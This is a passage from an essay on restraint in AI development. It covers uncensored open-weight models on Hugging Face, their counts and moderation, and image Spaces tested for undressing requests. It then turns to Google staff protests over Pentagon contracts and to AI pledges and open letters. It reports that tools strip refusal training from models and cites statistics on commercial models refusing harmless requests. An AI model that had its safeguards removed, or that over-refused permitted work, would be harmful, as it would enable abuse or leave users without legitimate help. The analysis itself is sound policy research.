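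Kilcher does not appear to have released another model like GPT-4chan. The criticism may have deterred him, or the joke may not have been worth repeating. His quick return to ordinary work also helped his critics because, unlike He Jiankui, he still had professional relationships to lose.

### How many uncensored models there are

An uncensored model is a published model that someone has modified to remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several groups have tried to count such models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looks at their use in cybercrime. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tracked who publishes and downloads them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original models from copies that others have compressed to run on home computers. The most recent figure comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears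 to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models up to early 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Pages matching certain search terms, up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Pages created from January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with "uncensored" or similar tags in July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

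The totals differ mainly because they are based on different definitions. The largest includes GPT-J, which never tended to refuse requests. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so his total includes some models that people use mainly for interactive fiction. Still, the models mostly fit their descriptions. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests, and on average they complied with 80 percent, compared with about 19 percent for ordinary models.

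These models are a small part of the hub, which had over two million models when Sokhansanj collected his data. The 8,608 pages in his data had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than one popular ordinary model from Alibaba. One person can also account for many downloads, for example by renting a new server each day and downloading the same file each time.

The number of uncensored models is growing fast, however. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a tool appeared that automates most of the work. Over the next four and a half months, they averaged about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

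### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and attempts to generate malicious code. It also forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people who appear in it, and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face can remove material and suspend or close accounts. It does not ban uncensored models as such, and whether one breaks the policy depends on what its uploader designed it to do.

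In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised in its name as suitable for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the pseudonymous account that had posted it still offered another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions to get the files. Other accounts openly marketed models for attacks, and one claimed to have tested its model on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

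One possible explanation is that moderators judge a model by its description, since they cannot tell from its weights what somebody means to do with it. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, says it considers how a project's owners configure, document and market it. Its staff have told users that uncensored models are acceptable for good-faith research, but not for malicious ends (GitHub). This is a sensible way to protect researchers, but uploaders write their own descriptions, so a rule about marketing may only teach them to market more discreetly. The same model under a duller name would be just as useful to an attacker, though fewer attackers might find it.

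Hugging Face has less excuse for hosting models whose purpose is obvious. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models that have explicit file names, were made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, and plainly break the policy. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a competing site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, and users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The Oxford Internet Institute had analysed some 35,000 deepfake models and expected Civitai's new policy to remove them all from that site. The two counts may not cover the same models, but if they roughly do, most had not yet appeared on Hugging Face.

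### Tools that undress people

Hugging Face also offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model in the browser on the company's own infrastructure, without downloading it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study published in July 2026 by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

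Bouchaud and Semenzin also used a language model to look for safeguards in the source code of popular Spaces that generate images or video. It found that 3 percent checked outputs in some way and none checked users' requests. This method could miss safeguards inside the underlying model or on an outside service, though the first test suggests there were few of those.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people wanted. The Spaces returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualize somebody in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as offering sexual content. The figure could also be too high,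 because people may reword failed requests and try again, and those whom other tools have turned away may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar one. But even half that share would be alarming on a general-purpose image editor.

Two days after the study appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asking what it was doing about the problem. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, repeats reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. This is true of models that people run at home, but less convincing for Spaces, which Hugging Face runs and can switch off. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) proposes automatically testing whether Spaces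 keep a real person's identity while removing the clothes, so that the hub could still allow consensual sexual images. The company could test the most popular Spaces and turn off those that fail, without inspecting every request.

### Reactance

Condemning these models might make people want them more. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when somebody threatens a freedom people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it. The urge should be stronger the more they value the freedom and the more heavy-handed the threat is. They might do the forbidden thing, find it more attractive or turn against whoever forbade it.

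Experiments broadly support him, although the size of the effect varies a lot with the setting. In the 1970s, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs in university lavatories and found that a stern order not to write on the walls attracted more graffiti than a polite request. In an experimental vaccination game run by Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016), making the first vaccination compulsory reduced uptake of a second, voluntary one by 39 percent among people who already disliked vaccination.

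Reminding people that they are free to refuse can make them more likely to comply. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2000) asked passers-by for bus fare. Ten percent gave money after an ordinary request, and 47.5 percent did when the person asking added that they were free to accept or refuse. Researchers have since questioned the data in many of Guéguen's studies, so a difference this large deserves suspicion. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies did find that the phrase usually increased compliance, but many of those studies came from the same French researchers.

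Disapproval alone doesn't seem to have this effect reliably. A well-known 1972 study reported that couples grew more in love when their parents interfered. When Colleen Sinclair and colleagues repeated it in 2014, they found that disapproval from friends and family was associated with less love and commitment. The couples may have responded differently from Betsch and Böhm's volunteers because those friends and relatives mattered to them. The volunteers were reacting to a rule they already resented, as an uploader who distrusts AI companies might react to an open letter from those companies' employees.

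None of these experiments involved AI developers, and the effect of publicity can be mistaken for reactance. People may download a condemned model because the condemnation told them it exists. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledged that their study could lead people to the tools. GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads do not help distinguish the two effects, because Kilcher's video was advertising the model at the same time. A better test would compare Hugging Face's download counts for a condemned model with those for similar models that nobody had criticized, before and after the criticism. The removal in October allows another test. If reactance is strong, downloads of the same account's remaining models should have jumped by more than the removed model's former users can explain.

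### Refusals of harmless requests

Many people may want an uncensored model because ordinary ones annoy them by refusing safe requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. Later models generally do better, but the problem remains. Hugging Face encountered it while investigating the July break-in (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). The Z.ai model it turned to still had its safety training, so the company needed control over the model more than it needed an uncensored one.

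Publishers of uncensored models cite both flaws in commercial models and their own freedom. Eric Hartford, creator of the popular Dolphin family, argued in a 2023 essay that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that models should not impose American values on everyone. He also wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." The first two arguments are about usefulness and fairness, but the last is a claim to freedom that even a more useful and fairer commercial model would not satisfy. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine", but he named the tool Heretic, which suggests that he also enjoys being one.

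Words such as "uncensored" and "unrestricted" are weak evidence of defiance by themselves, because they also describe the model to people searching the hub. Someone who only wants help with a crime novel would search for them too.

The way people use the models fits a practical motive better than outrage. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, cybersecurity tools 16 percent, and document processing another 16 percent. A quarter of the projects were explicitly malicious, and 10a Labs classed the rest as ambiguous. New projects became more common when ready-to-run copies were easier to get, some months before the surge in new models. Sokhansanj similarly found that jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow the release of major open-weight models, which gave people something new to modify.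 If outrage were the main cause, the jumps should follow scandals instead, though neither study tested for that.

Hugging Face's statistics suggest that people who upload uncensored models to win admiration on the site will usually be disappointed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the average uncensored model had 15,461 downloads but only seven likes. A few very popular models pull up the average number of downloads, and people may praise uploaders elsewhere, on Reddit or in chat groups. No large survey appears to have asked uploaders or users about their motives, though one would be an inexpensive way to learn more.

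### Users, defiant developers and sellers

People who use an uncensored model at home risk almost no damage to their reputation, because nobody sees them do it. Stigma might make them less likely to admit it, but probably not less likely to download the model. If ordinary models refused fewer harmless requests, people who want help with fiction or security work would gain less from using an uncensored one. This would be a form of deterrence by denial, but it would not deter people who want to make fake nude images of a classmate.

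Public condemnation is most likely to encourage developers who publish partly to annoy respectable researchers. Kilcher was unusual among them because he also wanted to work with those researchers. Somebody with only a screen name and a friendly chat group has less reason to care what 360 professors and students think. Other hobbyists have a better chance of influencing such a person, for example by arguing that a model advertised for ransomware will lead to new rules for everybody who shares models. They could also say that removing the refusals has made the model stupid, which a developer proud of his skill might mind more than any moral complaint.

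Customers have to be able to find sellers. Venice.ai, which offers access to 144 models and charges by the amount of text it handles, commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford. According to 10a Labs, it also sells mainstream models such as Claude and Gemini. It needs banks and card companies too, so its suppliers and payment processors could put pressure on it if the public came to see its products as shameful. Payment processors put this kind of pressure on Civitai. But a company that advertises freedom from censorship can use mild criticism in its marketing, and a criminal who sells hacking tools on Telegram would welcome the publicity.

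Three accounts produced 52 percent of all the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and only about a quarter of the accounts that publish original uncensored models also make copies. The largest account takes requests from the public and has had roughly 3,000 discussions with its users. Another belongs to a student for whom uncensored models were a small part of a collection of more than 26,000. These people seem more interested in collecting and sharing models than in defying anyone. They have built up followings under their screen names over years, and they could stop copying models that somebody has marketed for crime without giving up much of what they do. A polite request might be quite effective, and few people seem to have tried one.

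### Removing, gating and not promoting

10a Labs argues that removing an original model achieves little because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. People repackage each original 2.4 times on average. A determined person can still get a removed model, as the copies of GPT-4chan showed in 2022, but removal can reduce casual use. Sokhansanj found that five accounts served about 61 percent of all recorded downloads of uncensored models, and twenty served 86 percent. If a hub closed a few large accounts over repeated violations, many casual users would have to look elsewhere, and some would not bother. 10a Labs' own figures support the idea that convenience affects use. The Dolphin models power 30 percent of the projects it found, mostly because another popular site lets developers install them with a single command.

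Removal is also the measure most likely to make the uploader a martyr. Gating is milder because it lets researchers keep access to a model like GPT-4chan if they identify themselves to the hub or the uploader. But an uploader who wants customers will approve nearly everyone, and anyone approved can post an ungated copy. Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies often don't require the login that the original publisher required. Gating therefore works only if the hub also removes ungated copies.

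Hugging Face can also leave a model up but stop promoting it. According to ConductAtlas (2026), its policy allows it to "unrank" content, which would keep the model out of the lists and search results where most visitors would find it. The uploader may not notice, and has less to complain about than after a ban. Unranking would have been an obvious first step for the image editors that AI Forensics tested, which had reached the top of the default ranking. However, people can still reach an unranked model through links shared elsewhere. The "Not For All Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents as a way to spare people unwanted violent or sexual content, is weaker still. Only about 17 percent of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* carried it, and people looking for such content could treat it as a recommendation.

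Hugging Face has a reputation to lose, unlike most of the accounts it hosts, and it may soon have a much larger owner. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to models from everyone. The sale had not closed by early December, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026)). The US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia could easily afford more moderators, and a senator's letter about sexual images of children would embarrass it in front of customers and regulators. But it also sells the chips on which people run open models, and has promised developers that they can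 choose any models they want. If it removed too many models, developers could accuse it of breaking that promise and take theirs to another hub.

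## Staff protests and open letters

Unlike most account holders on Hugging Face, employees of the large AI developers are known by their real names, have careers to protect and may be hard for their employers to replace. They have used this position several times to try to stop their own company, most visibly at Google, where they succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026. Other researchers and campaigners have appealed to the whole field through pledges and open letters.

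### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with software, because human analysts could not keep up. Google supplied some of the AI, and most of its employees found out from news reports in March 2018. Managers had worried about the publicity. In an email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, had warned colleagues that weaponized AI was "red meat to the media".

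Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Nearly 4,000 people signed, almost 5 percent of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers sent a letter of support, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

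About two weeks after the resignations became public, Google said it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ran out in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes this decision to the backlash. Days later, Google published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. This was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the staff had wanted. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its promise, and that he intended to keep working with the military in other areas.

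The promise did have some effect. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the principles may not fully explain the withdrawal.

Staff protests deterred Google from continuing with Maven, but the Pentagon carried on without the company. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military customers, took over much of the work. By March 2026 the Pentagon was demonstrating a version that could manage every step from choosing a target to attacking it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

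### How the weapons pledge ended

Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. The year before, according to TIME, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. No comparable protest followed the 2025 change, which gave researchers no particular contract to object to.

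In January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. He signed a classified agreement hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract says the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But lawyers told Beatrice Nolan (2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).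 One of them, Charlie Bullock, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Oracle alongside SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

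The Google letter grew to about a thousand signatures, and a few people left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, resigned and published a long account of his attempts to stop the deal. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the BBC knew of other staff who had left or were preparing to, but gave no total. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

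Liguori, who had worked on using AI to save electricity, objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel as well as to the Pentagon deal. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had come to see her own project as "building the nice face of the devil". She had concluded that Google was using harmless work, and the people who did it, to protect its reputation, and a resignation removes some of that protection.

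### What gives employees leverage

An employee can hurt a company by leaving or by embarrassing it. Leaving hurts more when the employee's skills are scarce, but hardly anyone is worth as much to an employer as Noam Shazeer, who helped build an early chatbot at Google and later co-founded a chatbot company. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology and brought him back. He was leaving again by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

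Turner (2026) describes his campaign at Google in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He judged that the company would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might care about losing ten who were hard to replace, or even one. He decided to appeal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had joined when it had about thirty employees. Around 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules to give Dean specific demands to make.

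Turner chose not to rely on a large group of senior people threatening to resign together. Pichai could have offered a few of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million each. If some accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and each would have less reason to resign alone. A threat from one indispensable person avoids this problem, but its success depends entirely on that person.

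Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's court challenge to the Pentagon. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave, because the final contract contained no binding limits. That is a reasonable guess, though Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost. He left Google that summer, but nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

The brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and might back out again. Its researchers' signatures on the brief added to their worry. Employees can therefore make their company a less attractive supplier even when its managers ignore them, though in this case they gained a few weeks at most.

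Embarrassment had more effect at OpenAI than at Google. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to staff protests, at least one senior resignation and a boycott of ChatGPT by some customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published parts of OpenAI's contract protected Americans from surveillance somewhat better than Google's contract did. OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits and then signed immediately after Anthropic refused, so its critics had an unusually simple case to make. Google signed two months later, when many people had stopped paying attention.

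### Why the second protest failed

About a thousand employees signed in 2026, a quarter as many as signed the Maven letter in 2018. Alphabet more than doubled in size in between, so the share of employees who signed fell from nearly one in twenty to roughly one in two hundred. About a dozen people resigned in 2018, equal to 0.3 percent of the number who signed. Four named people had left over the Pentagon deal by late October 2026, equal to 0.4 percent, and there may have been more. Signatories were no more likely to quit in 2018, so the prospect of mass resignations was probably not why Google gave in that year.

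Google had also made it harder for employees to organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company afterwards shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Managers never announced the Pentagon deal to staff, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles about the Israeli contract, moderators deleted any that contained the word "genocide".

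Protest had become riskier too. In 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins over the Israeli contract. Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr the day after a vigil he had helped organize for people killed in Gaza, according to In These Times. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs and employers' belief that AI may soon replace engineers have weakened employees' position.

These changes mattered more because Google had more to lose by refusing the contract than it did in 2018. Its share of the first Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although executives hoped for much more later, and nobody threatened the company for leaving. In 2026, Google had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. A judge later described that as illegal retaliation, but Google could not have counted on a court to rule in its favor. Some of its rivals had also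 accepted similar terms already, and it is much harder for critics to shame one company for doing what seven others do.

The threat of punishment probably explains more of the difference than the decline in signatures does. If so, the lesson from Google is that staff disapproval can sway a company when the stakes are modest, but not when a government is pressing hard for the opposite. But the evidence comes from only two disputes, and many other things changed between them, including the company's size and the party in power.

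Employees did win a smaller concession in November 2026. Google DeepMind's contracts contained a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. Staff protested that it could silence warnings about dangerous AI, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reports that an executive then told British staff the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. Liguori had already ignored it. The concession was minor for Google compared with giving up a Pentagon contract, but it gives employees less to fear from resigning publicly.

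DeepMind's British staff had also begun trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A union could make it harder to break up a protest by buying off a few people. But it would still need members willing to stop work over a contract most of them would never see.

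Some internal restraint seems to have survived. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He is not reassured, because a reviewer can recognize a weapons project when the contract is for drones, but not when it permits any lawful use. Under such a contract, the company may never learn that its model helped choose a target.

### Pledges and letters

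People who sign a pledge make a promise about their own conduct, and others can later check whether they kept it. An open letter asks someone else to act, so its signers don't break their word if they do nothing more. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter asked others to act and also put off their own experiments, whereas most appeals about AI have only asked others to act.

| Appeal | Who signed | What they promised or asked for | What happened |
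|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, July 2018 | At first about 2,400 people and 160 organizations, including Google DeepMind | Not to take part in or support the development or use of such weapons | Some signatories' companies now supply the Pentagon for any lawful use |
| Letter on giant AI experiments, March 2023 | Eventually more than 30,000 people | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading laboratory paused |
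| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Eventually more than 100,000 people | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | More than forty organizations | Keeping humans in charge of AI | No known change at a laboratory |

Of the four, only the 2018 pledge committed its signatories to limit their own work. They included DeepMind's founders, as well as Jeff Dean and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is also among the Pentagon's eight suppliers. Hassabis could reply that selling a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons, and that Google's contract discourages that use. Turner answers that a company cannot excuse itself by agreeing not to check how its model is used. He thinks a signatory in this position should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit to abandoning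 it, or quit.

The pledge was hard to enforce. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and people could disagree in good faith about what counted as "support". But Dean had signed it voluntarily, so Turner could hold him to it eight years later. Turner could not have done so if Dean had only signed a letter asking governments to ban such weapons.

According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that Google's principles had not changed. By the test Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, a leader who felt no norm against weapons work would simply have defended the change. The norm apparently still had enough force that Hassabis felt he had to explain the change away, though it was weaker than the explicit rule Google had in 2018.

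Signing a general statement can be much easier than applying it. In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a call for international limits on AI that named mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The following February, at a conference in Paris, Turner asked Russell to speak up for Anthropic before the Pentagon's deadline. Russell condemned the Pentagon's threat from the stage, and the audience voted almost unanimously, by show of hands, for the association that had organized the event to issue a statement. The association had promised to poll its members first, but it never held the poll or issued a statement.

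This account comes from Turner, who was angry. The organizers told him that they had too little time, and some of the people he approached may have worked behind the scenes. But the Pentagon's lawsuit with Anthropic lasted for weeks, and Google took two more months to sign, so researchers who had endorsed the principle had plenty of time to apply it to a company.

### Did any laboratory slow down?

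The pause letter contained the most specific demand, so compliance with it is the easiest to check. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to immediately and verifiably stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. In April 2023 Altman said the letter lacked technical detail. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

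The superintelligence statement was no more effective. Two weeks after it appeared, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, although it promised to build a "humanist" kind that people could control. Public unease may have influenced that wording, but the team still set out to build the technology. In November 2026, Meta's chief said superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

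It is too early to judge the effect of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, but none of the leading AI developers. They may not have expected to persuade laboratories directly. A developer can ignore a teachers' union's opinion of its engineering, but may find it harder to ignore the union's influence on legislators who are concerned about votes.

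Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about it in August, up from 38 percent in December 2022. The pause letter may have contributed, but it was only one of many things drawing attention to AI, and millions of people had started using ChatGPT in the meantime. Campaigners have found it easier to show that the public agrees with them than to show that they changed people's minds. When the Future of Life Institute published the superintelligence statement, it also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

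Politicians responded to the pause letter. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act mentioned it when they called for a world summit on very powerful AI. Britain held such a summit in November. The final AI Act included duties for developers of the most capable models. The letter probably helped, but officials were already drafting the law, and some had wanted it to cover such models before the letter appeared.

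Letters from laboratory staff have been somewhat more successful at influencing law than company policy. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, asked AI companies to let people speak about risks without retaliation. That September more than a hundred employees of leading laboratories urged California's governor to sign a safety bill, but he vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law on safety frameworks, which also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. People who had worked inside the companies seem a much more plausible source of this provision than a petition by 100,000 outsiders, though legislators had other reasons to include it.

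### Do worse people replace those who leave?

A common argument against resigning is that the company will hire someone with fewer scruples. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a reckless release. Ten of them resign, and the company replaces them with ten people, only one of whom would refuse. That leaves 11 researchers who would refuse, so a manager who wants to go ahead will meet less resistance.

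When one company has turned down military work, another has been ready to take it. Palantir took over from Google on Maven, and OpenAI was ready to work on classified networks as soon as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. He argues that a second large company's refusal might still have encouraged others to resist, though this can't be tested now.

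Evidence about individuals is less clear. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. This looks worse than if less careful people had replaced the two leaders, since nobody took over the team as a whole. But Leike had complained that the team was already struggling to get the computing power it needed, so staying might not have saved it.

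Employees who leave on principle also bring their principles to their next company. Leike joined Anthropic, which other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Five years after its founding, Anthropic refused the Pentagon. If its founders had all stayed at OpenAI to argue from the inside, there might have been no leading laboratory willing to refuse.

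Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 complicates this encouraging example. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, warned that the race to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to get there first. This applies the replacement argument, that somebody worse will win if we stop, to a whole company. The argument can justify staying in almost any race, whether or not the person making it is right about the competitors.

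A researcher deciding whether to resign should probably ask what staying would let them do. Someone who can delay a launch or demand a test gives up influence by leaving. Liguori had asked for a team discussion of the Israeli contract, and a manager had refused even that, so she gave up very little influence by leaving and gained the freedom to talk to journalists. A useful study would check whether teams that lost objectors tested their later releases less than similar teams that lost none.

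### Do warnings advertise the product?

Another objection, which critics raised over GPT-2, is that people who call AI dangerously powerful are also telling investors that it is powerful. This objection is most convincing when company leaders give the warning. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on building more powerful models, and investors kept funding them.

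The idea that warnings about AI are good advertising fits former employees less well, because a company that believed it would have little reason to discourage their warnings. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares that could be worth more than everything else they owned. Google DeepMind still had a lifetime ban on criticism in 2026. These agreements suggest that companies expect public criticism by former staff to hurt them overall. They do not prove that companies fear warnings about superintelligence in particular, because they cover all criticism, including ordinary complaints about managers.

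The content of a warning also matters. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori with researchers who quit because AI might one day turn on humanity. Liguori objected to what her employer was already selling, and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". Investors would struggle to read her objection as a boast, but Coxon's warning about superintelligence could more easily impress them.

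A warning that impresses investors can also alarm legislators. Common Dreams quotes a congresswoman who asked in November 2026 how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. The same resignation could raise a company's value and make a costly law more likely. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by tracking investment, job applications and proposed laws in the weeks after prominent resignations and comparing them with similar weeks when nobody quit.

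### Developers with no employer

Someone who removes the safeguards from a model at home has no colleagues who could walk out and no contracts that staff could oppose. A pledge from an online account would be almost worthless, because its owner could abandon the account the next day. The pause letter did not concern such people, because none of them could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Letters that ask for a law might eventually affect them, but the restraint would come from the law, and only if somebody could identify them.

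Staff protests could still indirectly affect the people who make uncensored models, because almost every such model starts as one that a company or research group trained and published. Employees who persuaded their company to delay a dangerous open-weight release, or to test it properly first, would affect everyone who might have modified the model. They would have to act before the release, because people who have downloaded the weights no longer need the company's staff.

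Pledges might also work for the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies on Hugging Face, because they have followers they could lose. If they publicly promised not to repackage models marketed for crime, their users would notice a breach and might object. This would not stop a newcomer, but far fewer people would download the newcomer's copies.

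## The charge that safety norms protect large AI companies

The Google employees who resigned over military contracts gave up well-paid jobs, so it would be hard to accuse them of self-interest. Companies that call for caution are more open to that charge. Since 2023, supporters of open-weight models have argued that the companies warning about dangerous releases would profit if people came to see their free competitors as reckless.

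OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else can run. If another company publishes a model that is nearly as good, customers can run it themselves or rent it from the cheapest host, and the closed companies may have to cut their prices. If publishing such models becomes disreputable, some customers will avoid them, some developers will stop releasing them, and the closed companies will gain without improving their own products. A norm could suit these companies even better than a law, because it doesn't need to pass a legislature or survive a court challenge. The companies also run many of the tests used to decide which models count as dangerous.

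### The quarrel of 2023

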